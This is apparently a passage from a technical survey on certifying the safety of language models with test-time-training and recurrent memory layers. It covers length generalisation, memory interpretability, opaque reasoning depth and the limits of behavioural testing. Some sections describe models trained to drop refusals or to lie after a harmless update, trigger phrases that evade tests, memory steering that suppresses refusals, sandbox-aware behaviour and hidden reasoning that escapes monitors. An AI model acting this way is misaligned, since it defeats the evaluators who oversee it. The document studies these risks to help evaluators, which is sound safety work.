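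They also tested how much the opening of a text still affected the model's predictions at the end, by comparing its predictions after the full text with those after only the recent part. They measured the difference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 after the full text, but gives each 0.5 after the recent part, the difference is 0.3. After 8,192 tokens, the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 still depended strongly on the first tokens. A model whose memory contracted quickly would have shown almost no difference.

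To test the hypothesis directly, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the official models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, in which the memory did not always start at zero. They kept the training texts short, tried four kinds of starting state, and measured perplexity on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
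|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | slight improvement | still failed | still failed |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | still failed |
| The final state of a different text | worked | worked | worked |
| The final state of the previous part of the same text | worked | worked | worked |

Models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000 after 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, in which they started from the final states of other texts. The benefits extended beyond perplexity to retrieval. After training on 2,048-token texts with the fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit pass-key in 256,000 tokens every time.

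Large memory values alone did not cause the failure. The repaired model's memory was larger than the original's at almost every position, but its statistics no longer changed much after position 2,048. A limit on memory size, such as the one proved for the delta rule, would therefore not have shown which model worked.

These results give evaluators a practical way to work toward certifying the rule. A short period of extra training can prepare a model for many more states, and if the distribution of states then stops changing with length, tests at moderate lengths also give some evidence about much longer ones. The extra training takes very little compute, but it changes the slow weights, so evaluators would have to run their tests afterwards.

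They also give reason to doubt that such training would prepare a model for an attack. In the largest model, noise with the right mean and variance could not replace real states, which suggests that training on one kind of state does not prepare a model for another. The successful starting states came from ordinary text. Someone who chooses each token to steer the memory could produce states as unfamiliar to the model as the long-text states were before the extra training.

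Good predictions on ordinary text also do not show that a model's answers are safe. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a few update steps on the user's own prompt, with no harmful data, raised the average share of harmful requests that models answered at least once in ten tries from 4% to 17%. The share barely changed for the larger models. None of the models tested had meta-learned layers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a TTT layer.

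### TTT layers on longer texts than in training

More recently, *Universal Test-Time Training* examined length in layers that do learn by gradient steps. Its models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 32,000-token texts, then tested on 3,000 books up to position 128,000. Later parts of a book are slightly easier to predict even for a model that has forgotten the beginning, so the paper compared each model with one that had no fast weights and could see only the last 4,096 tokens.

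Within the training length, the LaCT memory reduced perplexity by about 1% relative to this comparison model, which has no such memory. The advantage disappeared near position 85,000, and LaCT did slightly worse after that. Two other designs, which divide the memory into many small networks and use one for each read or write, kept an advantage of about 3.5% up to position 128,000. Some TTT layers can therefore grow far beyond the training length and still reduce perplexity.

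On the RULER retrieval test at 64,000 tokens, the three TTT designs scored between 3.3% and 3.7%, while the model without fast weights scored 3.4%. An evaluator who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that two of the memories were still working well, although they barely helped the model retrieve information.

Similar losses occur in small models with a delta-rule memory. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) trained Gated DeltaNets on sequences of about 1,000 tokens and tested them on sequences up to 128 times as long. In one task, the model had to remember 128 pairs and answer questions about them. The number of pairs was the same at every length, so in longer sequences the model only had to remember them for longer. At 128,000 tokens, the normally trained model answered 25.6% of the questions correctly. In another task, it applied a rule that was the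 same in every example and had nothing new to remember. Its accuracy was only about 42%, but hardly changed with length.

Jiang then changed how training traces later errors back to earlier memory states, rescaling the error signal when it became too weak. Accuracy on the 128 pairs rose to 41.7% at 128,000 tokens, although Jiang had chosen the settings using the same test lengths. The improvement was less dependable elsewhere. On a task that combined remembering a rule with applying it, the new method did better in only 29 of 48 comparisons between matched training runs. In a larger model, it reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points on longer chains of steps absent from training, but it helped on a harder version of the same task. Extending coverage can be less straightforward than the Mamba-2 experiments suggest.

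Memory drift over a long input is also a practical problem outside language. *tttLRM* (2026), which uses LaCT layers to reconstruct 3D scenes from a series of images, found that the memory could gradually lose earlier views. Keeping the less important fast weights close to their running average reduced the drift and improved the results without further training.

### The same network trained ten times

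A network may, in some training runs but not others, learn to work on sequences far longer than those it was trained on. In *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, Thornton, Shey and Su (2026) trained a recurrent network with 507,000 parameters and no TTT layer to output the last digit of a running sum. For the inputs 7, 5 and 9, the correct outputs are 7, 2 and 1. The task needs only ten states and one rule for moving between them.

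They trained ten copies of it, each with a different random seed, on sequences of 5 to 20 digits. They then tested each copy on sequences of up to two million digits, 100,000 times the maximum length in training. Six of the ten copies made no errors at any tested length. These runs are good evidence in favor of rule-level certificates, since a learned rule can remain exact over trajectories far longer than any in training.

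The other four copies each applied a consistent but incorrect rule. Their final accuracies were 84.4%, 67.6%, 20.1% and 10%, which is chance. All ten copies had the same architecture and kind of training data. A developer could not certify the design once and apply the certificate to every trained copy, because the learned numbers determined which copies worked.

Moderately long tests were not enough to identify the copies that would stay accurate on much longer sequences. At ten times the training length, a standard recurrent network called a GRU averaged 96.8%, about the same as the new network's 96.6%. At 100,000 times, no GRU copy scored above 30.3%. Thornton and colleagues write that "standard-scale testing cannot certify this regime". The copy that fell to 67.6% did so only after about 2,700 digits, so a test 100 times as long as the longest training sequence would have ended before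 the drop.

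## How the memory state turns into behaviour

Users see only the text that the network produces after it queries the memory and passes the result through its remaining layers. A certificate about the memory therefore matters only if the certified property still holds, in some useful form, in that text.

Reading a single-matrix memory preserves the size and contraction guarantees. If the memory's size is at most 7.09 and the query has length 1, the answer's size is also at most 7.09. If two such memories differ by at most 0.0142, their answers to the same query also differ by at most 0.0142. But networks often pass the answer through a normalisation layer, which rescales vectors to a standard length and can magnify small differences. For example, if two memories return (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), their answers differ by about 0.014 before rescaling to length 1 and by about 1.41 afterwards.

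Choosing a word can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a model always picks the word with the highest score, or logit, and "Sorry" scores 2.01 while "Sure" scores 2.00. Raising the score for "Sure" by 0.02 would then change the first word of the reply from "Sorry" to "Sure", so the reply would no longer begin as a refusal.

### A lower inner loss with worse predictions

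The regret bounds described earlier limit the inner loss, so they would support a claim about behaviour only if a lower inner loss reliably led to better outputs. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found that it does not in layers whose inner loop learns to associate keys with values. They mainly tested a 760-million-parameter language model with LaCT layers, the large-chunk design mentioned earlier. They also tested a LaCT model that predicts how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, and ViTTT, an image classifier.

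In one experiment, the number of gradient steps that the memory takes on each chunk was increased in trained LaCT models. The inner loss fell, as expected, but the language model and the scene model both got steadily worse at their tasks.

In another experiment, they reversed the inner loop so that each step increased the inner loss. They retrained every model from scratch so that the slow weights could adapt to the change. They also tried reading the memory with the key instead of the query. The table gives the results; PSNR measures image accuracy in decibels.

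| Version | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoints: PSNR (higher is better) | Image classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The differences are small and the table has no error ranges, so the improvements may be noise. Even so, a model whose inner loop increases its own loss at every step performs about as well as one whose inner loop reduces it.

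Reversing the memory's update step can leave its later outputs unchanged while making the inner loss rise instead of fall. LaCT and ViTTT replace the squared error with the inner loss −f(k)·v, which falls as the memory's answer f(k) points more strongly along the value v. For a linear memory of two numbers, a descent step of size b adds bvk. With b = 0.5, the key (1, 0) and the value 1, an empty memory becomes (0.5, 0), and the inner loss falls from 0 to −0.5. If the step is reversed but the outer loop has learned to produce the value −1, the memory again becomes (0.5, 0), so every later output is the same, but the inner loss rises from 0 to 0.5. This works for a memory with any number of layers, because changing the sign of v changes the sign of the whole loss.

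The delta rule does not have this symmetry. Reversing its step gives s + b(s·k − v)k, which moves the memory's answer further from the value each time. At b = 0.5, each repetition of the same pair multiplies the error by 1.5, and changing the sign of v does not prevent this. The ascent result therefore shows that the inner loss can be irrelevant to behaviour in some designs, but not that Kimi K3 would work with its updates reversed.

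Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that in practice such layers do not work as memories. This seems too broad. Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, and a model can predict most of them without looking up anything specific. In the pass-key test by Yang and colleagues, the plain delta rule almost always retrieved the hidden number, which requires some kind of memory. The narrower conclusion still rules out using the inner loss to certify behaviour. As *Universal Test-Time Training* puts it, the two loops optimise different quantities.

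### The same layer written as attention

Liu and colleagues explain their results by rewriting the layer as a form of attention. Ordinary attention compares the current query with every earlier key and adds up the corresponding values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In linear attention, the weight is the product of query and key, so the network can add all the key-value products into one matrix as it reads instead of keeping a separate record of each token.

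Their theorem applies to a memory whose last layer is linear and has no bias, which means that it multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds no constant. Let φ(x) stand for the features that the earlier layers of the memory compute from an input x, so that the memory's answer is φ(x)W. A gradient step on a key k then adds φ(k)ᵀg to W, where g is the step size times the direction in which the answer should move to reduce the loss. After the inputs 0 to t, reading the memory gives

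oₜ = φₜ₊₁(qₜ)(W₀ + Σ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

where the sum runs over those inputs, and φᵢ means the features as the memory computes them at step i. This is linear attention with φ(q) as the query, φ(k) as the key and g as the value.

In the two-token example, token A added 0.5 times its key to the memory, and token B then added −0.15 times its own. The query (1, 0) matches A's key with weight 1 and B's with weight 0.6, so the answer is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.41, the same as from the step-by-step updates. Momentum only changes how much each write counts. If half of each step carries over into the next, A's write counts 1.5 times after B is processed, and the answer is 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66, which also matches the step-by-step result.

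The theorem also allows a less surprising explanation of why extra gradient steps do damage. Changing the number of steps changes the attention operation, but the slow weights were trained with the original one, so the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from the lower loss. Li and colleagues saw something similar in TNT, which predicted best with the chunk size used in training.

The result does not cover memories with a nonlinear last layer, or end-to-end designs such as TTT-E2E, whose inner loss comes from the network's final prediction. Liu and colleagues say Titans meets the conditions, but they tested only LaCT and ViTTT because those had public implementations.

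Liu and colleagues simplified the LaCT language model in stages to find out how much its extra components contribute. The best version, which changed only the last matrix of the memory during use, had a perplexity of 15.93, compared with 16.43 for the full design. Simplifying the model all the way to plain linear attention raised perplexity to 16.80. For this model, then, learning during use adds little to a fairly familiar kind of attention.

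The sum has a separate term for each earlier token, so an evaluator can work out how much each token contributed to an answer, as researchers do with attention. In the example, A contributed 0.5 and B contributed −0.09.

But the terms still depend on history. B's value in the rewritten sum was −0.15 only because A came first, and it would have been 0 if B had come first. The features can change too. In the earlier example of a memory that returns w₁w₂ for the key 1, the feature of that key is w₁. One gradient step from the weights (1, 0.3) changes it from 1 to about 1.02, so the same key has a different feature the next time it arrives. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a full-size layer of this kind, in which every weight matrix of a multi-layer memory changes as the model reads. For such a layer, we can use the sum to explain an answer once we know the text and all the intermediate states, but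 not to predict what effect the same tokens would have after a different text.

A developer can remove much of this dependence by updating only the last matrix, which keeps the features fixed. With LaCT's inner loss, g is then the step size times v, whatever the memory already contains. A version of the language model that updated only the last matrix and did not rescale the weights after each update had a perplexity of 16.31, slightly better than the full design. In that version, a token's write to the memory depends only on the vectors that reach the layer, although the layers below can still make those vectors depend on earlier text.

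### Reading and editing the memory

An evaluator who knows the form of the layer still doesn't know what a particular memory contains. Researchers have begun to examine matrix memories with tools they first developed for other parts of a network. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapts one such tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that approximates a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Each pattern in WriteSAE's dictionary has the same form as a single write to memory, which stores some content under some cue.

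Young tested the patterns in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Wherever a pattern was active, Young replaced the layer's own write with the pattern. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original than deleting the write did. The patterns therefore reproduce part of the writes' effect on the output, as well as resembling them.

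A formula in the same paper traces a write all the way to a word. If a write stores the content c under the cue a, it changes a word's logit by about

G(a·q)(c·u)

where q is the query that later reads the memory, u is the vector that the network uses to score the word, and G is the product of all the retention factors since the write. For example, after 100 tokens at a retention of 0.99, G is 0.37. If a·q is 0.8 and c·u is 2, the write raises the logit by about 0.59, which multiplies the word's odds by 1.8. The derivation starts from the same cancellation as the contraction proof. It also assumes that later keys hardly overlap with the cue, so that later corrections do not erase the content.

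In one head, the formula closely matched the measured changes for eight patterns, with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. It was less accurate when Young used it to choose new edits. Over 2,000 trials with a single edit, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16.

Larger edits had a strong effect on the text. Young wrote the formula's direction into three consecutive positions at three times the normal strength. The target words, which the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, then appeared in every 20-token continuation, compared with 33.3% of continuations without the edit. Words that did not fit the context never appeared. A few writes to one head can therefore change a model's output, but Young edited the memory directly, and an attacker would have to find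 text that produces the same writes.

The method was less successful in a larger model. In one head of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, inserting the pattern beat deleting the write only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The dictionary for that head reproduced the memory's numbers more accurately than the small model's dictionary did, so a good fit to the memory again did not guarantee the right effect on the output. Dictionaries that Young trained from different random seeds also shared fewer than 1% of their patterns, so an evaluator can't treat any one of them as the definitive list of what a memory may contain.

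*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words a given memory state makes more likely in several Mamba models. The estimate is based on how a small change in the state affects the network's final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts.

One prompt was about what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is located. Although the prompt never mentions Seattle, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word in one layer's memory in Mamba-2 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Wang and Reid also applied the lens to the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which is where interpretability researchers usually look. In those vectors, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border". A monitor that examined only those vectors would have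 missed, at that point in the prompt, a concept that the memory still held.

The lens can also miss things. When another prompt asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the top 100 in the memory, yet the model correctly answered 5. So an evaluator who finds no trace of a harmful instruction in the memory can't rule out that the model is using one.

Wang and Reid also edited concepts, in both the memory and the vectors between layers. In Mamba-2, the new concept became one of the five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But the models often failed to reason with it. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the scientist's first name, a typical failure is to answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, editing the memory alone produced the right answer in 16 of 90 such trials, while editing the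 memory and the vectors together never did. So being able to read a concept, or to make the model say it, is weak evidence about how the model will use it.

Researchers understand some simpler skills in more detail. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit for recall, in which the network pairs each token with the one before it and adds the pairs to the memory. But explaining how a model recalls the next word in a repeated phrase is still much less than explaining how it refuses a request.

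### Reasoning that leaves no text

Evaluators also learn about a model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This is useful partly because an ordinary transformer can't do a very long calculation without writing some of it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps between points that a person can read.

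Calculating the depth means breaking the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and counting the steps on the longest path between readable points. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding eight numbers takes three steps, which reduce them to four sums, then two, then one. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the calculation gives only an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,662.

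Memory can greatly increase the depth. For a transformer with L layers and width D processing T tokens, the depth grows as L(log T + log D). For a general recurrent network, it grows as (L + T)log D, because each token's calculation may have to wait for the previous token's. With 60 layers, 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the depth is about 1,700 for the transformer and 1.5 million for the recurrent network, ignoring constant factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit in terms of L, T and D for unreadable memory that persists between sessions, since the model can keep reading, processing and rewriting it.

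The worst case doesn't apply to every recurrent layer. A shallow parallel calculation can reproduce a DeltaNet's output. Liu and colleagues found a similar parallel form for LaCT when only the last matrix changes and the layer does not rescale its weights. When the features change too, each update depends on the previous one through a series of nonlinear functions, and this parallel form no longer works. Freezing the memory's earlier layers therefore makes the recurrent layer easier to analyse and helps keep its opaque depth low.

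Sheffield and colleagues define "readable" more strictly. A model's tokens are readable if they got their meaning from ordinary pre-training, the developer has not added new symbols or given the old ones a different kind of content, and training never sends gradients back through them.

By this standard, meta-learned test-time training adds substantially to the depth. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can reach lower layers at the next step only through the chosen token. TTT-E2E adds another path, because the error in the final prediction changes weights further down and later tokens pass through the changed weights. According to Sheffield and colleagues, a model's weights could in principle be set so that these updates carry all the information in the last layer back to the first. TTT-E2E itself is more limited, because it can change only weights in the last quarter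 of its blocks.

The outer loop makes this path more worrying by training the model to use it. In dynamic evaluation, an older and simpler method, a model takes gradient steps on the text it reads, but its training never rewarded it for using those steps to store information for later. Meta-learning does reward this, because it sends gradients back through the weight updates. The same process that teaches a model to store the Supplier's name could also teach it to store half-finished reasoning that no one can read.

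Sheffield and colleagues say this is "considerably less bad" than full opaque recurrence unless the updates are very frequent. In full opaque recurrence, a network feeds its final internal vector, instead of a word, back into its first layer at every step. Over 128,000 tokens, such a network has 128,000 chances to continue a hidden calculation, whereas TTT-E2E, which updates about every 1,000 tokens, has about 128. They also accept that another reasonable definition might be more lenient towards many forms of test-time training. They base their argument on what the design permits and what training encourages, and have not observed a trained model reasoning in this way.

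Opaque serial depth is well suited to a rule-level certificate because it depends on the architecture, the training method and how the developer runs the system. An evaluator can therefore put an upper bound on it for every memory state without reading any of them. The maximum session length limits the depth if memory resets between sessions, but the depth can keep growing if memory persists. A low bound would give evaluators more reason to expect long chains of reasoning, including harmful plans, to appear in text that they can monitor, though it would not show that the model behaves safely.

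### Whether safety features survive the updates

In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes monitoring a learning system's internals more directly, using a method it calls differential interpretability. Evaluators would identify the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, then check after each batch of updates whether those features survive. If 50 features produced refusals, checking them would take far less work than testing every possible prompt. The checks might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. The initiative acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist.

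In a TTT layer, many of these features survive automatically because they are in the slow weights, but the memory can still stop them from working. Suppose a fixed feature triggers a refusal whenever its input is above 1, and a harmful request gives it an input of 1.2. If the memory adds −0.4 to that input, the total is 0.8 and the model does not refuse, even though the feature is unchanged. The check would therefore have to cover both the feature and what the memory sends to it. In TTT-E2E, the feature itself could also change if it is in one of the MLPs that the model updates.

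Young's formula suggests how such a check might work. If the refusal feature's direction replaced a word's scoring vector, the formula would estimate how much each write pushes the model towards or away from refusing. An evaluator could learn that direction once for a TTT layer with fixed slow weights and use it in every session. But Young learned the patterns from memories that ordinary web text produced, and Wang and Reid's lens also averages over ordinary text. These tools may be inaccurate if an attacker steers the memory into an unusual state, so evaluators would need to test them on hostile inputs before relying on them.

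## What tests before release can establish

Even if evaluators cannot prove that a model will refuse harmful requests in every memory state, they can test it. Tests provide direct evidence about the memory states the model enters. For any other state, evaluators need a reason to expect similar behaviour, and a theorem about ordinary networks shows that identical behaviour before an update is not enough.

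### Two networks that differ only after an update

Bakman and colleagues start from a list of forbidden question-answer pairs. A model is aligned in their sense if it never answers a question on the list with an answer forbidden for it. It is robustly aligned, for a given set of training examples, if this remains true after one gradient step of any size on those examples. They prove that alignment does not guarantee robust alignment. An evaluator who can only ask questions and read answers cannot verify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions.

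The proof changes a network's weights without changing any of its answers. Suppose the last two layers multiply their input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

so a network with the weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ computes exactly the same function as the original. But gradient descent changes the two matrices separately, and the gradient for each depends on the other. The same training step therefore changes the two networks differently.

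Testing a network's outputs before release cannot always reveal its weights. For example, suppose a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes two hidden numbers, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = ax₂, and outputs 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂. The output is always x₁, so these tests cannot distinguish a network in which a is 1 from one in which a is 10.

Both networks now take one training step of size 0.1 on a harmless example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Before the step, both output 1, which is 1 too low. The step raises the output weight of h₂ from 0 to 0.1 in the first network but from 0 to 1 in the second, where h₂ is ten times as large. Suppose the input (0, 1) is a harmful request, and a network complies if its output is above 1. Both networks initially output 0 on this request. After the step, the first outputs 0.21 and the second outputs 10.11, so only the second complies.

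Changing a alone can produce any output above 0.11 in this example, and a general A, which also mixes the hidden numbers, can produce any output. The proof needs a few mild conditions, such as that the network makes some error on the training examples. It considers updates to only the last two layers and uses squared error, although Bakman and colleagues say that the construction extends to many other losses. In the two-page version of the paper, they say that one step can make a network with h hidden units produce up to h − 1 chosen forbidden answers, so a network with 4,096 hidden units could produce 4,095 answers that no question would reveal before the step.

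### Language models that fail after a harmless step

To test whether language models can have this weakness, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before an update and badly after it. They then updated these versions, and the ordinary models for comparison, with one gradient step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples.

They tested three kinds of behaviour. For harmful requests, an automated judge decided whether each answer was safe. For honesty, they trained the altered version to lie once it had been updated, then measured how often the model answered trivia questions correctly. For privacy, they checked whether the model revealed facts about invented authors that it was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives the results for Llama, with the value before the step listed first.

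| Test | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5%, then 97.3% | 95.4%, then 8.5% |
| Safe answers to harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | 96.6%, then 96.5% | 94.7%, then 42.7% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8%, then 58.2% | 54.9%, then 6.2% |
| Recovery of "forgotten" facts, from 0 to 1 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 |

The model still worked after the step. In the version altered for the privacy test, the score on questions about real-world facts fell only from 0.933 to 0.927. Further harmless training did not repair the damage to safety. After 200 steps on the same examples, the altered Llama still gave safe answers to only 18.5% of the AdvBench requests.

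The effect depended on the update's data and step size. It usually appeared with other instruction data too, but a step on maths problems left 92.3% of the AdvBench answers safe. Versions trained and updated with steps ten times as large failed even after maths problems. A second judge, which scored answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), gave the larger-step Llama an average of 1.03 on AdvBench before the maths update and 4.85 after it. With steps a tenth of the original size, the training did not produce the effect.

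Bakman and colleagues' experiments show that such models can exist, but they do not claim that ordinary training produces them. This possibility matters most to an evaluator who does not trust the developer. Unlike the networks in the proof, the altered models differ slightly from the ordinary ones before the update, so a broad enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that a developer could include any fixed set of test questions in the training and so pass that test too.

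### How far the theorem reaches

The paper mentions test-time training as one way models change, but the theorem does not cover a meta-learned update rule inside a layer. Any conclusion about TTT layers is therefore an inference from the theorem.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator asks questions only before the update. A TTT layer updates as it processes text, so an evaluator who gives the model a long text and then asks a question observes its behaviour after updates. If two systems with reset memory gave the same answers after every permitted text, they would behave the same in use, even if their weights differed. The obstacle for these systems is that there are too many permitted texts to test, which the theorem does not address.

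The theorem's objection applies to any test that reaches only the starting state. TTT-E2E takes its first gradient step after about 1,000 tokens. If a question and its answer together are shorter than that, the model produces the whole answer with the fast weights it had at release. An evaluator could send it thousands of one-sentence harmful requests, each in a new session, without observing an update. A delta-rule layer updates its state at every token, so even a short question tests it after some updates, though only at the very beginning of a trajectory.

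The objection also applies if someone changes the slow weights after the tests, because the theorem covers further outer-loop training, even on harmless data.

### Histories that the tests never produced

Even long tests cover only some of the histories a system will encounter. Shuo Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, considers histories that occur in deployment but that the tests cannot produce. An unsafe system could behave like a safe one on every history the tests can produce and misbehave on the others. Both systems would then give the evaluator the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the transcripts could distinguish them.

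Suppose evaluators test systems with persistent memory for up to 50 sessions, and customers use them for 500. One system refuses harmful requests throughout, and another stops refusing after session 60. Both produce the same test records, so more 50-session tests would not distinguish them.

More testing helps if the tests can produce the bad histories but rarely do. Liu proves that the number of test episodes needed for a reasonable chance of detection grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the chance that an episode reaches a bad history. If ε is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 episodes have a 63% chance of including at least one bad history, and 30,000 have a 95% chance. More testing doesn't help against an attacker's secret phrase. If the phrase is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random guess has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching it.

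*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models whose behaviour depends on a hidden feature of the context. It argues that tests of inputs and outputs cannot determine the risk in deployment when few tests are expected to contain that feature, even if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier answers. If the feature depends on a cryptographic secret, an evaluator with limited computing power cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

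Liu does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless. They help developers find faults, and they measure risk on the distribution of histories that the tests sample. To turn them into a certificate for deployment, evaluators need what Liu calls bridge assumptions, which connect the tested histories to the others. The possibilities listed are:

- Support expansion, which means extending the tests until they include the missing histories. For persistent memory, this would mean running sessions one after another for as long as customers might.
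- Structural restrictions, which limit how differently the system can behave on untested histories. A developer might confine the memory to a region that evaluators have already checked.
- Trusted non-behavioural evidence, such as an examination of the weights or of the model's internal features.
- Other assumptions that link the two sets of histories, for example that future users will resemble the people whose conversations supplied the tests.

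A TTT layer can be structurally restricted so that its update is provably a contraction. Only recent inputs then have much effect on the layer's memory, so evaluators could reproduce the effect of years of earlier sessions with much shorter tests. They would still have to show that the rest of the network does not magnify the small remaining difference in memory.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves that white-box probing, which examines a model's internal features, can avoid the limits on question-and-answer tests. But we have to assume that the probe detects the relevant feature, and Wang and Reid's lens sometimes missed a concept that the model was using.

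### What 3,000 clean trajectories show

Suppose evaluators run 3,000 trajectories drawn independently from a stated distribution and see no failures. If each trajectory fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.001 this is about 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. The evaluators can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

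For small p, the number of clean trajectories they need is approximately

n = ln(1/α)/p

where α is the chance of error they accept, here 0.05. To claim a limit of 0.01%, they would need about 30,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Even the lower figure may be too high for a popular product, because with a million sessions a day it would allow 1,000 failures daily.

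The claim applies only to trajectories from the tested distribution and of the tested length. If the evaluators ran texts of 32,000 tokens, they have not measured what happens at 128,000. More tests of the same length would not help, because a network can begin to fail only on much longer sequences, as one of Thornton and colleagues' networks did. Longer tests are practical when memory resets, since 3,000 texts of 128,000 tokens contain 384 million tokens. With persistent memory, a year of daily 32,000-token sessions contains about 12 million tokens, so 3,000 simulated years would take about 35 billion, and the sessions within each year would have to run in order.

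Each session counts as one test, however many questions it contains. Suppose evaluators run 30 sessions and ask 100 questions in each. The 3,000 answers are not independent, because all the answers in a session depend on the same developing memory, and one bad state could spoil many of them. If all 30 sessions are clean, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share of bad sessions is below about 9.5%.

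*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, gives an example of how shared conditions can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a hidden condition holds throughout 1% of attempts, and the agent completes each of two steps exactly when it holds. Separate tests of the steps would give a success rate of 1% for each. Evaluators who multiplied these rates would expect the agent to complete both steps once in 10,000 attempts, but it would do so once in 100. In a TTT system, the memory state could be such a hidden condition.

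The risk also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Suppose a task has four steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 1%, and the agent has 100 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. That chance rises to about 1.8% if the agent keeps the steps it has completed, because it then needs only four successes in total.

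The same test record can support very different certificates, depending on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a record of ten failed attempts at each of a task's four steps. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports a 1% limit on the chance of completing the task over at least 169 attempts in deployment if failures erase all progress, but over only 10 if the agent keeps it. Their analysis applies however progress is stored, including in persistent memory. A developer who switches from reset to persistent memory could therefore invalidate a certificate without changing the AI model's answer to any single question.

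Their certificate also assumes that the success rates in the tests are upper limits on the success rates in deployment after every possible history, including whatever the agent has in memory. They call this the transport assumption and note that the tests do not check it. The assumption would be false if an agent used its memory to get better at a step with practice.

Evaluators also have to fix the number of tests and the criterion for passing in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and a developer keeps running new batches of 3,000 trajectories until one has no failures. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having none, so the developer has about a 64% chance of getting a batch that appears to support the certificate within 20 tries.

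*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes these limits explicit by giving every certificate a scope outside which the certificate does not apply. The scope covers the task distribution, the model versions and how the models are connected. For a TTT system, it would also have to include the trajectory length, when the memory resets and the chunk size, if that affects the output.

### Sandboxes, frozen copies and forecasts

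Random samples of ordinary use give an average failure rate but show little about how a system reaches a bad state. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators map the kinds of behaviour a learning system can develop and forecast how a particular deployed system will change. They describe behaviour by a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). The profile is much smaller than the memory state, but it leaves out individual facts, such as a password the system memorised in an earlier session.

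For the mapping, evaluators would build sandboxes, controlled environments in which many copies of the system go through long series of sessions. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, including attacks. They could also use simulated users who react to what the system says, or let the system choose its next input, for example by calling a tool. The last two options allow feedback between the system's answers and its later inputs, which a fixed script cannot reproduce. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system might behave differently if it recognises the sandbox as a test.

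At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend the system's learning and measure its profile with benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Suspending learning prevents the system from learning from the test questions. For a TTT layer, a better method is to copy the complete memory state, ask each question to a separate copy with the updates still running, and then discard the copies. This leaves the original's memory unchanged and tests the system as it would run in use. With its updates switched off, the system might answer a long question differently.

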